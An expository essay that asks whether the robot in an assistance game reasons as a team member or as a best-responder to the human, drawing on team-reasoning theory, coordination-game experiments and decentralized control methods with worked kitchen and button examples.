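# Is the robot in an assistance game a team member or a maximizer of the human's reward?

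## What is an assistance game, and what is team reasoning?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working on the same task. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff depends on, so the robot has to work out what she wants while helping her. Team reasoning is an idea from economics and philosophy. Someone reasons as a member of a team when she asks which combination of actions would be best for the group, and then does her part in it. The two ideas are rarely discussed together. But a person and a robot with the same payoff look much like a team, so it is natural to ask whether the robot in the model chooses as a team member or as an individual whose goal is to satisfy the person.

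*Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes a household robot that helps a person make a blueberry pie. The robot's plan counts as helpful if the pair spends less effort than the person would spend cooking alone. We can change the example so that the robot doesn't know the recipe. The owner wants either a pie or muffins, more often a pie, and she has just put a bowl of blueberries, which go into both, on the counter. The robot can bring the pie dish or the muffin tin.

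The robot could start from a prediction that the owner puts the berries out first whatever she is baking. The berries then don't indicate which dish she needs, and the pie dish is more likely to be right because pies are more common. Or the robot could start from the best arrangement for the two of them, in which she puts out the rolling pin when she wants a pie and the berries when she wants muffins. Since the berries are out, the robot's part is to bring the muffin tin. Both lines of reasoning aim to get the owner the right dish, but they lead the robot to bring different ones.

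### The game, part by part

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the definition of an assistance game on which later work builds. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from someone's behaviour what reward she is pursuing. In an assistance game, the robot has one permanent objective, reward for the human, which it pursues better as it learns the human's reward function. The paper objects to having the robot adopt the inferred reward as its own, because a robot that learns from watching its owner in the morning that she wants coffee should not come to want coffee itself.

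The formal game has the following parts. The kitchen column is an invented illustration.

| Part | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | what stands on the counter |
| The human's actions | Aᴴ | put out the rolling pin, or put out the berries |
| The robot's actions | Aᴿ | bring the pie dish, or bring the muffin tin |
| Transitions: how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions | T | whatever either of them brings ends up on the counter |
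| The reward parameter, which only the human observes | θ | pie or muffins |
| The reward function, one for both players | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | 1 if the right dish arrives, otherwise 0 |
| The prior over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know | P₀ | an empty counter; pie with probability 0.7, muffins with 0.3 |
| The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count | γ | 1, since the game is short |

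The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and the reward parameter θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout the game. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. They then receive the same reward and observe each other's actions, and the world moves to its next state. In the kitchen, the game lasts two steps. The owner first puts something out while the robot stands by, and then the robot brings a dish.

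A policy is a complete rule for acting. The human's policy πᴴ may depend on everything that has happened so far and on θ, while the robot's policy πᴿ can depend only on what has happened so far. One of each makes a policy pair, and every policy pair has an expected payoff:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

A policy pair's J is the total reward over the whole game, with later rewards counting for less, averaged over everything that chance may decide, including what the human turns out to want. Both players share the same J, and the optimal policy pair is the one with the highest J.

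The reward parameter θ can specify much more than a choice between two cakes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game in a Minecraft-like world where θ is the complete block-by-block plan of a house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players receive +1 when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 when either makes a mistake. The human sees the plan, and the assistant has to infer it from what she builds.

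### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that gives one player the highest expected payoff when the other player's policy is held fixed. Suppose the owner puts out the berries whether she plans to bake a pie or muffins. The robot then learns nothing about her plan from seeing them. Bringing the pie dish has an expected payoff of 0.7 and bringing the muffin tin 0.3, so the robot's best response is to bring the pie dish. Suppose instead that she puts out the rolling pin for a pie and the berries for muffins. The robot's best response is then to bring the pie dish when it sees the pin and the muffin tin when it sees the berries, and the expected payoff rises to 1.

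Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Both kitchen arrangements are Nash equilibria. The good one is an equilibrium because no payoff is higher than 1. In the poor one, the robot brings the pie dish whatever it sees, so the owner gains nothing by putting out something else. And as long as she always puts out the berries, the robot can't do better than bringing the pie dish. Their payoff stays at 0.7 even though their interests are identical and both understand the payoffs.

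In a game with a common payoff, an optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium, because if either player could raise the payoff by changing policy alone, the pair would not be optimal. The kitchen example shows that an equilibrium need not be optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that computing the optimal policy pair is not the same as solving the game, because that pair is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. A real robot and human have not coordinated in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also leave for later the case in which several policy pairs are equally good.

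### The Hi-Lo game

Economists and philosophers have studied the same difficulty in a much smaller game, with no hidden information at all. Two players each choose High or Low, without communicating. They receive these payoffs, the first player's first:

| | Player 2: High | Player 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is called Hi-Lo. In a version by the economist Michael Bacharach, quoted in the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?*, each player gets £100 if both click on A, £1 if both click on B, and nothing if they click on different letters. Few people find it hard to play. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) cites an experiment in which 54 of 56 students chose High, the option with the larger payoff. In a second game, where High paid only a ninth more than Low, 54 again chose High.

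It is hard to explain why, because High-High and Low-Low are both equilibria. Let p be the probability that Player 1 assigns to Player 2's choosing High. Then High is worth 2p to her and Low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose High if p is above one third and Low if it is below. Player 2 is rational too, and will choose High if he thinks it likely enough that she will. Whether he thinks so depends on what he expects her to expect, and so on without end. As Gold and Sugden argue in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), this kind of reasoning shows only that each player should choose High if the other will. The same argument equally supports choosing Low if the other player will choose Low. In the standard theory, the fact that both players prefer High-High gives neither of them a reason to expect High from the other.

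A guess about the other player would give Player 1 a reason to choose High. If she thinks the other player is equally likely to choose High or Low, High is worth 1 to her and Low one half. Gold and Sugden accept that most theories of imperfect rationality explain the choice of High in a similar way, but they find it unsatisfactory that such a transparent game should need imperfection to explain it. Their objection is fair when applied to human reason. It matters less in engineering, because a designer can build a guess about the human into the robot even if the guess doesn't follow from rationality alone.

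### From "what should I do?" to "what should we do?"

Gold and Sugden locate the source of the puzzle in the question each player asks. "What should I do?" has no definite answer in Hi-Lo. "What should we do?" has an obvious one: High-High. Team reasoning takes that answer and derives an individual action from it. They write the inference out as a scheme with four premises, which run as follows in slightly simplified wording, where S is the group, U is a measure of how well things go for it, and A is a list with one action for each member:

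1. I am a member of S.
2. Every member of S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge in S.
3. Every member of S wants U to be as large as possible, and this is common knowledge in S.
4. A gives a higher U than any other combination of actions, and this is common knowledge in S.

Conclusion: I should choose my part of A.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. To identify with a group, in the second premise, is to think of it as a single agent with a single objective. This premise matters most. A player who thinks of herself and her partner as two separate agents cannot use the scheme, however much she cares about her partner's payoff. The third premise specifies the objective, U. In Hi-Lo, Gold and Sugden take U to be the payoff that the two players have in common. The fourth premise requires a single best combination.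 If two combinations tie for best, the scheme yields no conclusion. Gold and Sugden set that case aside, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set aside games with several optimal policy pairs.

In Hi-Lo, the players are the group and identify with it, both want the common payoff to be high, and High-High is the unique best combination, so under the scheme each concludes that she should choose High. This conclusion is unconditional because no premise mentions the probability p. Gold and Sugden argue that each player still has grounds for expecting the other to choose High, because the scheme directs one member to do her part only in situations where it directs the others to do theirs. If all of them are rational, her confidence in them results from the reasoning, whereas the individual reasoner needed it as a starting point.

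The scheme also covers ordinary individual choice. If the group has only one member, the premises describe a person pursuing her own objective by taking the best action open to her. On Gold and Sugden's account, a person cannot reason both as an individual and as a member of a group at once about the same decision, because the two ways of reasoning presuppose different answers to the question of who is acting.

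Bacharach and Sugden, who developed the theory separately, disagree about when people reason as team members. Bacharach thinks it depends on framing, a psychological process that the reasoner does not control. Something in the situation, such as the visible chance of a common gain, brings the concept "we" to mind, and a player who sees the problem as one for "us" goes on to reason as a team member. She takes the group's goal as her own and does her part even when she knows that some of the others may not see the problem the same way. Sugden leaves more to choice. A person may or may not endorse team reasoning, and someone who has endorsed it acts on it only if she has reason to believe that the others have endorsed it too. She need not pursue the group's objective alone if they fail to reciprocate. Gold and Sugden compare this with a treaty that binds the countries that have ratified it only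 once enough of them have done so.

### Two readings of the robot

We can state the question about the robot exactly by applying Gold and Sugden's distinction to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition. The question does not appear in this form in the papers on assistance games.

According to the team reading, the robot reasons as a member of a human-robot team. It treats the human and itself as one unit of agency, compares policy pairs (πᴴ, πᴿ) by their common expected payoff J(πᴴ, πᴿ), finds the pair that maximises it, and carries out πᴿ, its own half of that pair.

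According to the individual reading, the robot's objective is the human's reward, and it chooses its own best response to her behaviour. It takes as given a prediction of her policy, πᴴ, which may come from data, a model or a guess, and maximises J(πᴴ, πᴿ) over πᴿ alone.

"Reasoning" need not mean conscious deliberation in either claim. In *Team Reasoning*, a survey of the field, Gold treats the theory as a description of a system's goal and the logic by which its output follows from that goal, whatever mechanism produces the output. We can therefore ask whether a robot is a team member or a maximizer of the human's reward without assuming that it has a mind.

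J is the same function whether the robot is a team member or a maximizer of the human's reward, so we can't tell which it is from the definition of the game. We can't tell from good behaviour either. Gold and Sugden describe two ways that a pair of players could both come to choose High. Each player might think the other is equally likely to choose either option, and pick High because it has the higher expected payoff. Or each might reason as a member of the pair. An observer would see the same choices in both cases. Similarly, the kitchen robot that brings the muffin tin when it sees the berries may be doing its part in the best arrangement, or it may only have learned from past mornings that berries mean muffins.

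The researchers' vocabulary is weak evidence too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe solving an assistance game as finding a "team strategy", which sounds like the team reading, but each step of their procedure is one player's choice given a hypothesised other. They start with a human who acts as if she were alone and work out how a robot would respond to her. Next they consider a human who foresees that response, and finally a robot that interprets her actions accordingly. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, score a human and an assistant by how far their results fall short of those of the optimal joint policies. This standard measures results, so it can be applied whether the assistant is a team member or a reward maximizer.

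How a system arrives at its policy is better evidence. A search over pairs of policies has the form of team reasoning, though the robot may not be the one doing the reasoning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues carry out such a search by having a single imagined coordinator choose both policies. A search over robot policies with the human's policy held fixed has the form of individual choice. Laidlaw and colleagues train their assistant this way, as a best response to a model of human builders. With the assistant's help, the simulated human needed about 158 building actions instead of 200, and more of the house got built. So an assistant can be quite useful without any team reasoning in its training.

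The robot's behaviour can help us choose between the two readings when they predict different things. Suppose a game has a good equilibrium and a poor one, and the robot has no information about which the human expects. The team reading predicts that the robot will do its part in the good equilibrium whatever its estimate of her policy, while the individual reading predicts that its choice will depend on that estimate and will change if someone alters the estimate but not the payoffs. Experiments on people have followed a similar plan. In a small pilot, Bacharach and a colleague made the worse option in Hi-Lo more conspicuous to see whether a sense of group membership would bring players back to the better one, and Gold counts the result as modest support for team reasoning. Four later experiments compared team reasoning with a theory on which players respond individually to guesses about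 one another, with mixed results. A robot has an advantage as a test subject because the experimenter can set its estimate directly.

Individual and team reasoners also respond differently when the human does not do her part in the best policy pair. An individual reasoner that learns of this adjusts to what she actually does. A team reasoner of Sugden's kind no longer has the assurance its reasoning depended on, while one of Bacharach's kind keeps the group's goal and looks for the best contribution it can still make. A robot that defers to its owner by letting her switch it off, as in the off-switch game, may do so because it predicts that she will decide well, or because leaving the decision to her is its part in the best joint plan. To tell which, one would have to change the robot's prediction and see whether it still defers.

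## Is a shared payoff enough to make the robot a team member?

A shared payoff is not enough to make the robot a team member, because it defines success without settling how the robot chooses its actions. Team reasoning is one way of choosing actions, and an individual can pursue any payoff without it. A nurse may care only about a patient's recovery and still decide what to do by predicting the patient's behaviour and responding to it. The robot in an assistance game could reason the same way about the human whose payoff it shares.

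Gold and Colman (2018) make the point algebraically in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. Suppose a player tries to maximise λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, where x₁ is her own outcome and x₂ is the other player's. She is an egoist if λ = 1 and a complete altruist if λ = 0. In the Hi-Lo game the two outcomes are always equal, so the weighted sum is the same for every λ. Two complete altruists would therefore face the same payoffs and the same two equilibria as two egoists, and would have no better reason to expect each other to choose High.

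Altruism can make a difference in games where the players' interests diverge. In an assistance game they can't diverge, so making the robot care more about the human doesn't help it choose between equilibria. Gold and Colman conclude that team reasoning changes both the player's preferences, from her own to the group's, and the agent, from "I" to "we". The definition of an assistance game changes only the preferences.

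Two players whose intentions fit together aren't necessarily a team either. Gold and Sugden give the example of two people in conflict over a valuable resource. Each can offer to share it, backing down if challenged, or demand all of it and be ready to fight. If everyone knows that the first player always demands and the second always backs down, each is responding as well as possible to a correct belief about the other. But we would hardly say they are doing something together. Gold and Sugden argue that the collective element lies in the reasoning that produced the intentions, so philosophers who look for it in the intentions themselves will miss it.

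### Optimal pairs and mutual best responses

Economists sometimes call any group with a common payoff a team. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed this usage into a branch of economics called team theory. In their sense the robot is a team member by definition, but that definition doesn't specify how it reasons. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a strategy that every employee in a given category can carry out and that leads to a high payoff for the company. An employee can follow such a strategy without asking what would be best for "us".

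Emmons and colleagues credit Marschak and Radner with the observation that an optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium. To prove this for an assistance game, let (πᴴ\*, πᴿ\*) be an optimal policy pair.

1. If some robot policy πᴿ gave J(πᴴ\*, πᴿ) > J(πᴴ\*, πᴿ\*), then (πᴴ\*, πᴿ) would be a better pair than the best one, which is impossible.
2. If some human policy πᴴ gave J(πᴴ, πᴿ\*) > J(πᴴ\*, πᴿ\*), then (πᴴ, πᴿ\*) would be a better pair than the best one, which is also impossible.

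Two policies can be best responses to each other without forming an optimal pair, which must be at least as good as every other pair. Mutual best responses only have to be at least as good as the pairs that differ from them in one player's policy, so there may be a better pair that the players can reach only by changing both policies together.

Emmons and colleagues give an example with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The shared payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If each taxi chooses its group by tossing a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1.5. Neither taxi can raise it alone, because either choice has the same expected payoff when the other taxi tosses a coin. Tossing coins is therefore an equilibrium, although the taxis would get 2 if one always served the group going home and the other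 the group going to work.

Their main theorem concerns players who share a strategy, such as identical taxis running the same software. If no small change to the shared strategy improves the payoff, then no single player can gain by changing its own strategy, however large the change. This is useful for training methods that improve a policy in small steps, but it doesn't guarantee that they find the best combination of strategies.

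The taxis also have two best arrangements, since either can take the passengers going home. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier studied this in the 1990s as the coordination problem. When several joint plans are equally good, agents who choose separately may each carry out part of a different plan. Team reasoning doesn't break such ties either, so we need a game in which one equilibrium is better than the other to separate the two readings of the robot.

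### A game with two codes

Here is an invented game of that kind. An owner wants her robot to fetch either A or B, with equal probability, and only she knows which. She can press one of two buttons, x or y. When she wants A, she is standing next to x and would have to walk to y. When she wants B, she is standing next to y and would have to walk to x. The robot sees which button she presses and then fetches A or B. Both players receive 10 if it fetches the right thing and 0 if it fetches the wrong one, minus 2 if she walked.

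In the straight code, x means A and y means B. The crossed code swaps these meanings. The table gives the expected common payoff.

| | Robot uses the straight code | Robot uses the crossed code |
|---|---|---|
| Human uses the straight code | 10 | 0 |
| Human uses the crossed code | −2 | 8 |

When the owner and the robot both use the crossed code, she gets the right thing every time but always has to walk for it. This is still an equilibrium. If she alone switches to the straight code, the payoff falls to 0, and if she always presses the same button, it falls to 4. If the robot alone switches, the payoff falls to −2, and if it always fetches the same thing, the payoff falls to 3.

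Suppose the robot assigns probability q to the owner using the straight code and 1 − q to the owner using the crossed code. The robot's expected payoff is 10q − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 2 from the straight code and 8(1 − q) from the crossed code. The straight code is at least as good when 20q ≥ 10, or q ≥ 1/2.

This threshold doesn't depend on how much walking reduces the payoff. If walking took off 9 instead of 2, the crossed code would be worth only 1 to the pair, but the robot would still switch codes at exactly one half, because the owner has already walked or not walked by the time the robot chooses. The straight code's higher payoff therefore matters to a best-responding robot only as a clue to what the owner will do. A team-reasoning robot instead compares the payoffs of the two codes, 10 and 8, and uses the straight code.

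The two readings sometimes lead to the same result. If the human carries out her half of an optimal pair and the robot predicts this correctly, then by the proof above, the robot's best response earns as much as team reasoning would. The results can differ only if the robot is unsure which equilibrium the human expects, the human departs from the plan, or the robot's model is wrong.

Team reasoners can allow for the possibility that the human will not follow the team's plan. Bacharach's theory includes a probability, ω, that a given player reasons as a team member. As Gold and Colman explain, team reasoners choose the plan with the highest expected team payoff, taking ω into account. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its owner is a team reasoner and a 0.3 chance that she uses the crossed code out of habit. If the team's plan is the straight code, its expected payoff is 0.7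 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. If the plan is the crossed code, she will use it either way, and the payoff is 8. So the robot should use the crossed code unless ω exceeds five sixths. A best-responding robot that gave the straight code a probability of 0.7 would use the straight code, because it takes her behaviour as fixed. A team-reasoning robot counts on a cooperative owner to choose the crossed code too. This only works if she also knows ω and reasons in the same way.

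Sugden's theory leads to a different answer. Gold and Colman interpret the assurance he requires as ω = 1. In his later work, he also accepts an established convention as a team solution if it gives every player more than she could guarantee herself alone, even when a better convention exists. The crossed code would pass this test, so a robot that kept to it could be a team member in Sugden's later sense. If the robot was sure that its owner was a team reasoner too, it would not be a team member in Bacharach's sense.

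A wrong model affects the two robots differently. Suppose the designer enters the walking costs the wrong way round. The team-reasoning robot calculates that the crossed code is best and uses it, so if the owner uses the straight code, she gets the wrong thing every time. The mistake doesn't affect a best-responding robot with an accurate record of her past choices, because its decision doesn't depend on the costs. An inaccurate record would mislead the best responder but not the team-reasoning robot, which only compares 10 with 8.

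### Can an individual reasoner find the better code?

A defender of the individual reading can reply that the robot can do without team reasoning if it has a good reason to expect the straight code. Theorists have proposed several such reasons, and Gold and Colman examine most of them.

The simplest proposal is to assume that the other player is equally likely to make either choice, which favours High in Hi-Lo. Gold and Colman reject this assumption there because, if the argument for High were sound, the other player would follow it too, and the chances would not be equal. In the button game, the assumption doesn't even give the robot a reason to choose one code over the other, because both are worth 4 to it at q = ½.

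Another suggestion is salience: people often coordinate on whatever stands out, and the straight code stands out because it is free and has the highest payoff. Gold and Colman, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, object that the salience of a combination doesn't explain why a player should do her part in it. Their objection concerns what counts as a reason, and an engineer could answer that salience still helps to predict what people will do. But different features can stand out. If somebody had painted a picture of B on button x, the crossed code might be more salient, and a robot relying on salience would have to find out which feature its owner notices.

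John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed adding a principle of payoff dominance to the theory of rational play, under which rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. In the button game, that is the straight code. Harsanyi later gave the principle up because of an argument by Robert Aumann about a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each hunter wants the other to go after the stag, whatever he means to do himself, so the other learns nothing from his promise to hunt it. This argument doesn't carry over to assistance games. An owner who means to use the crossed code wants the robot to use it too, so she has no motive to mislead it about her plans, and the same holds whenever the payoff is common. The remaining complaint is that the principle doesn't explain why rational players would behave this way. The principle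 also requires each player to find the best combination and do her part in it, as team reasoning does, so a robot that followed it would be hard to classify as an individual reasoner.

Step-by-step reasoning about the other player is a more independent alternative to team reasoning. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative, each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. In the button game, a level-1 owner assumes that the robot is equally likely to use either code. The straight code is then worth 5 to her, pressing the same button every time 4, and the crossed code 3. So she presses the free button, and a level-2 robot expects this and uses the straight code, without either of them asking what "we" should do.

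This is a success for the individual reading, but it depends on where the steps begin. If they begin with a human who presses buttons at random, the level-1 robot learns nothing from her presses and has no reason to prefer either code. If they begin with a human who uses the crossed code out of habit, the robot responds with the crossed code, and so does the next human. Further steps don't change the code, because each player is already giving a best response. Gold and Colman add that the theory takes the lowest-level player's choices as given instead of treating them as rational responses. This is less of a defect for a designer if the starting assumption about the human is accurate.

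Gold and Colman also discuss strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which a player chooses as though the other could foresee her choice and respond to it. A robot reasoning in this way compares the straight code, to which the owner would respond for a payoff of 10, with the crossed code, to which she would respond for 8. It chooses the straight code. For people the foresight is only a heuristic. For a robot it could be literally true, because the manufacturer can fix the robot's policy and print it in the manual. If the owner reads the manual and responds as well as she can, then choosing the best robot policy leads to the optimal pair:

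max over πᴿ of [ max over πᴴ of J(πᴴ, πᴿ) ] = max over all pairs of J(πᴴ, πᴿ)

This reply suits robots better than the other individualist replies do, and it needs no prior guess about which code the owner favours. However, the owner has to learn the robot's policy and work out her best response to it. That is easy with two buttons, but few people could do it for a policy that covers a whole household.

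An individual reasoner might also decide to become a team reasoner because it would achieve more that way. The philosopher Susan Hurley suggested that people can choose between acting alone and acting as part of a larger unit by asking which better serves their goals. Gold and Colman object that it is unclear why the individual's goals should settle the matter rather than the group's. In an assistance game the goals are the same, so this objection doesn't apply. But if the owner's behaviour doesn't depend on how the robot reasons, a robot that adopts team reasoning and uses the straight code can expect 12q − 2. Whether that beats the alternative depends on q, so the robot would decide to join the team in exactly the cases where best response already recommended the straight code.

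### How people choose in coordination games

Team reasoning and level-k theory both predict High in Hi-Lo, so experimenters need other games to separate them.

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used games with several equally good options and one slightly worse one. In one example, two players each get 10 if they match on A, B or C, and 9 if they match on D, and only the payoffs distinguish the options. A level-1 player expects her partner to choose at random, so A, B and C are each worth 10 × ¼ = 2.5 to her and D is worth 2.25. Neither she nor any higher-level player chooses D. A team reasoner sees that two players who aim for a 10 have only a one-third chance of matching, for an average of 3⅓, while both can identify D and be sure of 9.

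The researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the team option in games of this type. The Nottingham results did not support team reasoning. Bardsley and colleagues count them in favour of cognitive hierarchy theory, but Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, report that players chose all the options about equally often in these games, which fits neither theory. Results may have differed between the two cities because of other tasks in the same sessions. The Amsterdam tasks encouraged people to look for the odd one out, which would draw attention to D, while the Nottingham tasks gave more room for picking favourites.

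In 2013, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden ran a study of eleven games in which each player chose one of three slices of a pie without knowing the other's choice. If both chose the same slice, they received the payoffs written on it; otherwise they got nothing. The first two slices were mirror images or copies of each other, so team reasoning always favoured the third. Gold and Jurgis Karpus list the results in their survey, and five of the games show the pattern.

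| First slice | Second slice | Third slice | Does step-by-step reasoning also favour the third? | Players choosing the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 9 | No | 74% |
| 9, 11 | 11, 9 | 10, 10 | No | 86% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 8 | No | 4% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | No | 18% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 11 | Yes | 96% |

The third slice was the most common choice in seven of the eleven games. Team reasoning predicted choices well when the third slice was fairer than the others, and badly when it was plainly worse without being fairer. The last two rows matter most for assistance games because they are the only ones in which both players always receive the same amount. In one of them, the theories agree. In the other, 82 per cent of players chose one of the tens and risked getting nothing. Every outcome in that game was equally fair, so fairness gave players no reason to choose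 the best plan.

Karpus and Gold point out that the 18 per cent has another explanation. Team reasoners might first rule out any outcome that is worse for everyone, which removes the nine, and then have no way to choose between the two tens. An experiment of this kind tests three assumptions at once: that people reason as a team, that they would do so in this situation, and that the experimenter knows the team's goal.

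The 2017 experiment extended the design to eighteen games, and in nine of them the two theories made opposite predictions. Neither theory succeeded in every game. Faillo and colleagues again found that people were more likely to choose the team option when it was more equal than the alternatives, and less likely when both alternatives were better for everyone. They conclude that no single theory is likely to explain how people coordinate. They also cite a study in which players sent one another written recommendations. Very few mentioned the difficulty of matching on one of two identical options, so many people may not notice the advantage of the odd one out.

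Other results that seem to bear on team reasoning are less relevant to assistance games, because the players' interests were partly in conflict. In a 2008 experiment by Andrew Colman and colleagues, slightly more than half of the players chose the team option in four games, and 86 per cent chose it in a fifth. In all five games the best outcome for the team was not an equilibrium, which the two-line proof shows can't happen when the payoff is common. Vincent Crawford and colleagues, also in 2008, tested pie games with one slice in a different colour. When that slice paid 5 to each player and the others paid 6 and 5, 90 per cent chose it, but only 7 per cent did when it paid 7 and 5 and the others paid 6 and 7.

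Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, studied games closer to an assistance game. The players' interests were perfectly aligned and some equilibria were better than others, but the consequences of failing to match would steer a step-by-step reasoner away from the best equilibrium. Team reasoning was the most common pattern, although the players varied in ways the theory didn't explain.

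A robot that assumed its partner was a team reasoner would therefore do well with some people and badly with others. In the game with two tens and a nine, two team reasoners would earn 9. If the robot played with the players of 2013, it would earn about 1.6 on average (9 × 0.18) by choosing the nine, and about 4.1 by picking one of the tens at random.

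## Who does the reasoning when an assistance game is solved?

A robot can't do its part in the best policy pair until someone has found that pair. In the button game we can find it by comparing a few numbers, but larger games have far too many pairs to list. Researchers handle this by imagining a third party who plans for both players. This planner closely resembles the team in team reasoning, so it matters whether the robot, the designer, or nobody does the planning.

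### The imagined coordinator

The method comes from control engineering, where several controllers may run one system, each with information the others lack. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) adds an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information that all the controllers share. The coordinator gives each controller a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to every piece of private information the controller might have. It prescribes a rule rather than a single action because the right action may depend on information only that controller has.

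In their introductory example, two controllers each choose between two actions. Both see a shared signal, each also sees a private one, and every signal has two possible values. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has 16 strategies and together they have 256 pairs. The coordinator sees the shared signal first, so it only has to compare 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of that signal, or 32 pairs in all instead of 256.

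An assistance game is simpler still, because the robot has no private information. The coordinator gives the human a rule from θ to an action, and it gives the robot an action. In the button game it works like this:

1. The coordinator doesn't know whether the owner wants A or B. It picks one of four rules for her: the straight code, the crossed code, always x, or always y.
2. The owner applies the rule to what she wants and presses a button.
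3. The coordinator sees the press and knows the rule, so it can update its probabilities for θ. Under the straight code, x means A for certain. Under "always x", the press changes nothing.
4. The coordinator tells the robot to fetch whichever thing is now more likely.

The four rules have expected payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 4, so the coordinator picks the straight code.

The coordinator is now the only decision-maker, and it acts on a world it can't fully see. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and there are general methods for solving it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every assistance game can be turned into a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter. For any policy pair in the game, the coordinator has a policy that gets the same reward. The button game has three world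 states (nothing pressed, x pressed, y pressed) and two possible wishes, so the coordinator's problem has six hidden states.

In most problems with several informed players, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player might have privately observed. Those problems are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them need time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game avoids this difficulty because the only private information is θ, which never changes. For the same reason, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's probabilities for θ and, in the human's case, θ itself. The human can follow such a policy because she has seen everything the robot has seen and can work out its probabilities.

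With ten buttons and ten possible wishes, the coordinator must still choose among 10¹⁰ possible rules for the human at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided searching through them all in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, so when it reaches a given step it already has the robot's planned response to each human action. It can then calculate the human's best action for each θ and discard the rest. This reduces the number of options per step from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|, and they prove that the result is still optimal.

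This works for the same reason as strong Stackelberg reasoning in the button game. A search over robot policies can replace a search over pairs of human and robot policies, as long as the human's policy is calculated rather than assumed to be fixed.

Malik and colleagues also allow for a human who makes mistakes, for instance one who is more likely to choose a better action than a worse one. The planner then finds the best robot policy for that human, which need not belong to the optimal pair. In this mixed case, the designer assumes how she chooses, but her actions still depend on the robot's plan.

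### Is the coordinator a team?

Nayyar and colleagues describe two older approaches in terms very close to the two readings of the robot. The person-by-person approach "takes the viewpoint of an individual decision maker", while the designer's approach takes that of "the collective team". Both are methods of calculation, not claims about how the controllers think. In one version of the person-by-person approach, the engineer guesses a strategy for every controller, replaces one controller's strategy with its best response to the others, and repeats this until no controller can improve the payoff alone. If the guess in the button game is the crossed code, the procedure stops immediately at a payoff of 8, whereas the coordinator reaches 10.

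Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, trace this field back partly to Marschak and Radner, the founders of team theory.

The coordinator supplies much of what Gold and Sugden's scheme for team reasoning requires. It finds the combination with the highest payoff and prescribes each player's part in it. But the controllers in the coordinated system only apply the rule they receive, and none of them has to think of the group as "us" or even know that the others exist.

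Nayyar and colleagues then show that the coordinator can be removed. It uses only information that every controller has, so each controller can run the coordinator's whole calculation and carry out its own part of the answer. A team reasoner does something very close to this. Some artificial players have been built this way. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review, describes the Bayesian Action Decoder, in which each player computes the choices of the same "virtual third-party agent" from public information. In a card game, hinting "red" or "yellow" came to prompt the other player to use its newest card, although neither word means that.

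Those players were trained together and knew each other's policies. A robot and its owner would instead have to start from the same prior, run the same calculation and break ties in the same way. Gold and Sugden's scheme has a similar requirement in its premises about common knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing the optimal pair doesn't solve the game. They call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both players with one coordination policy, though they think the calculation might help in training people to teach robots. For future work, they want to know how two independent players arrive at policies that are best responses to each other. That is a weaker goal than an optimal pair, since the crossed code would meet it.

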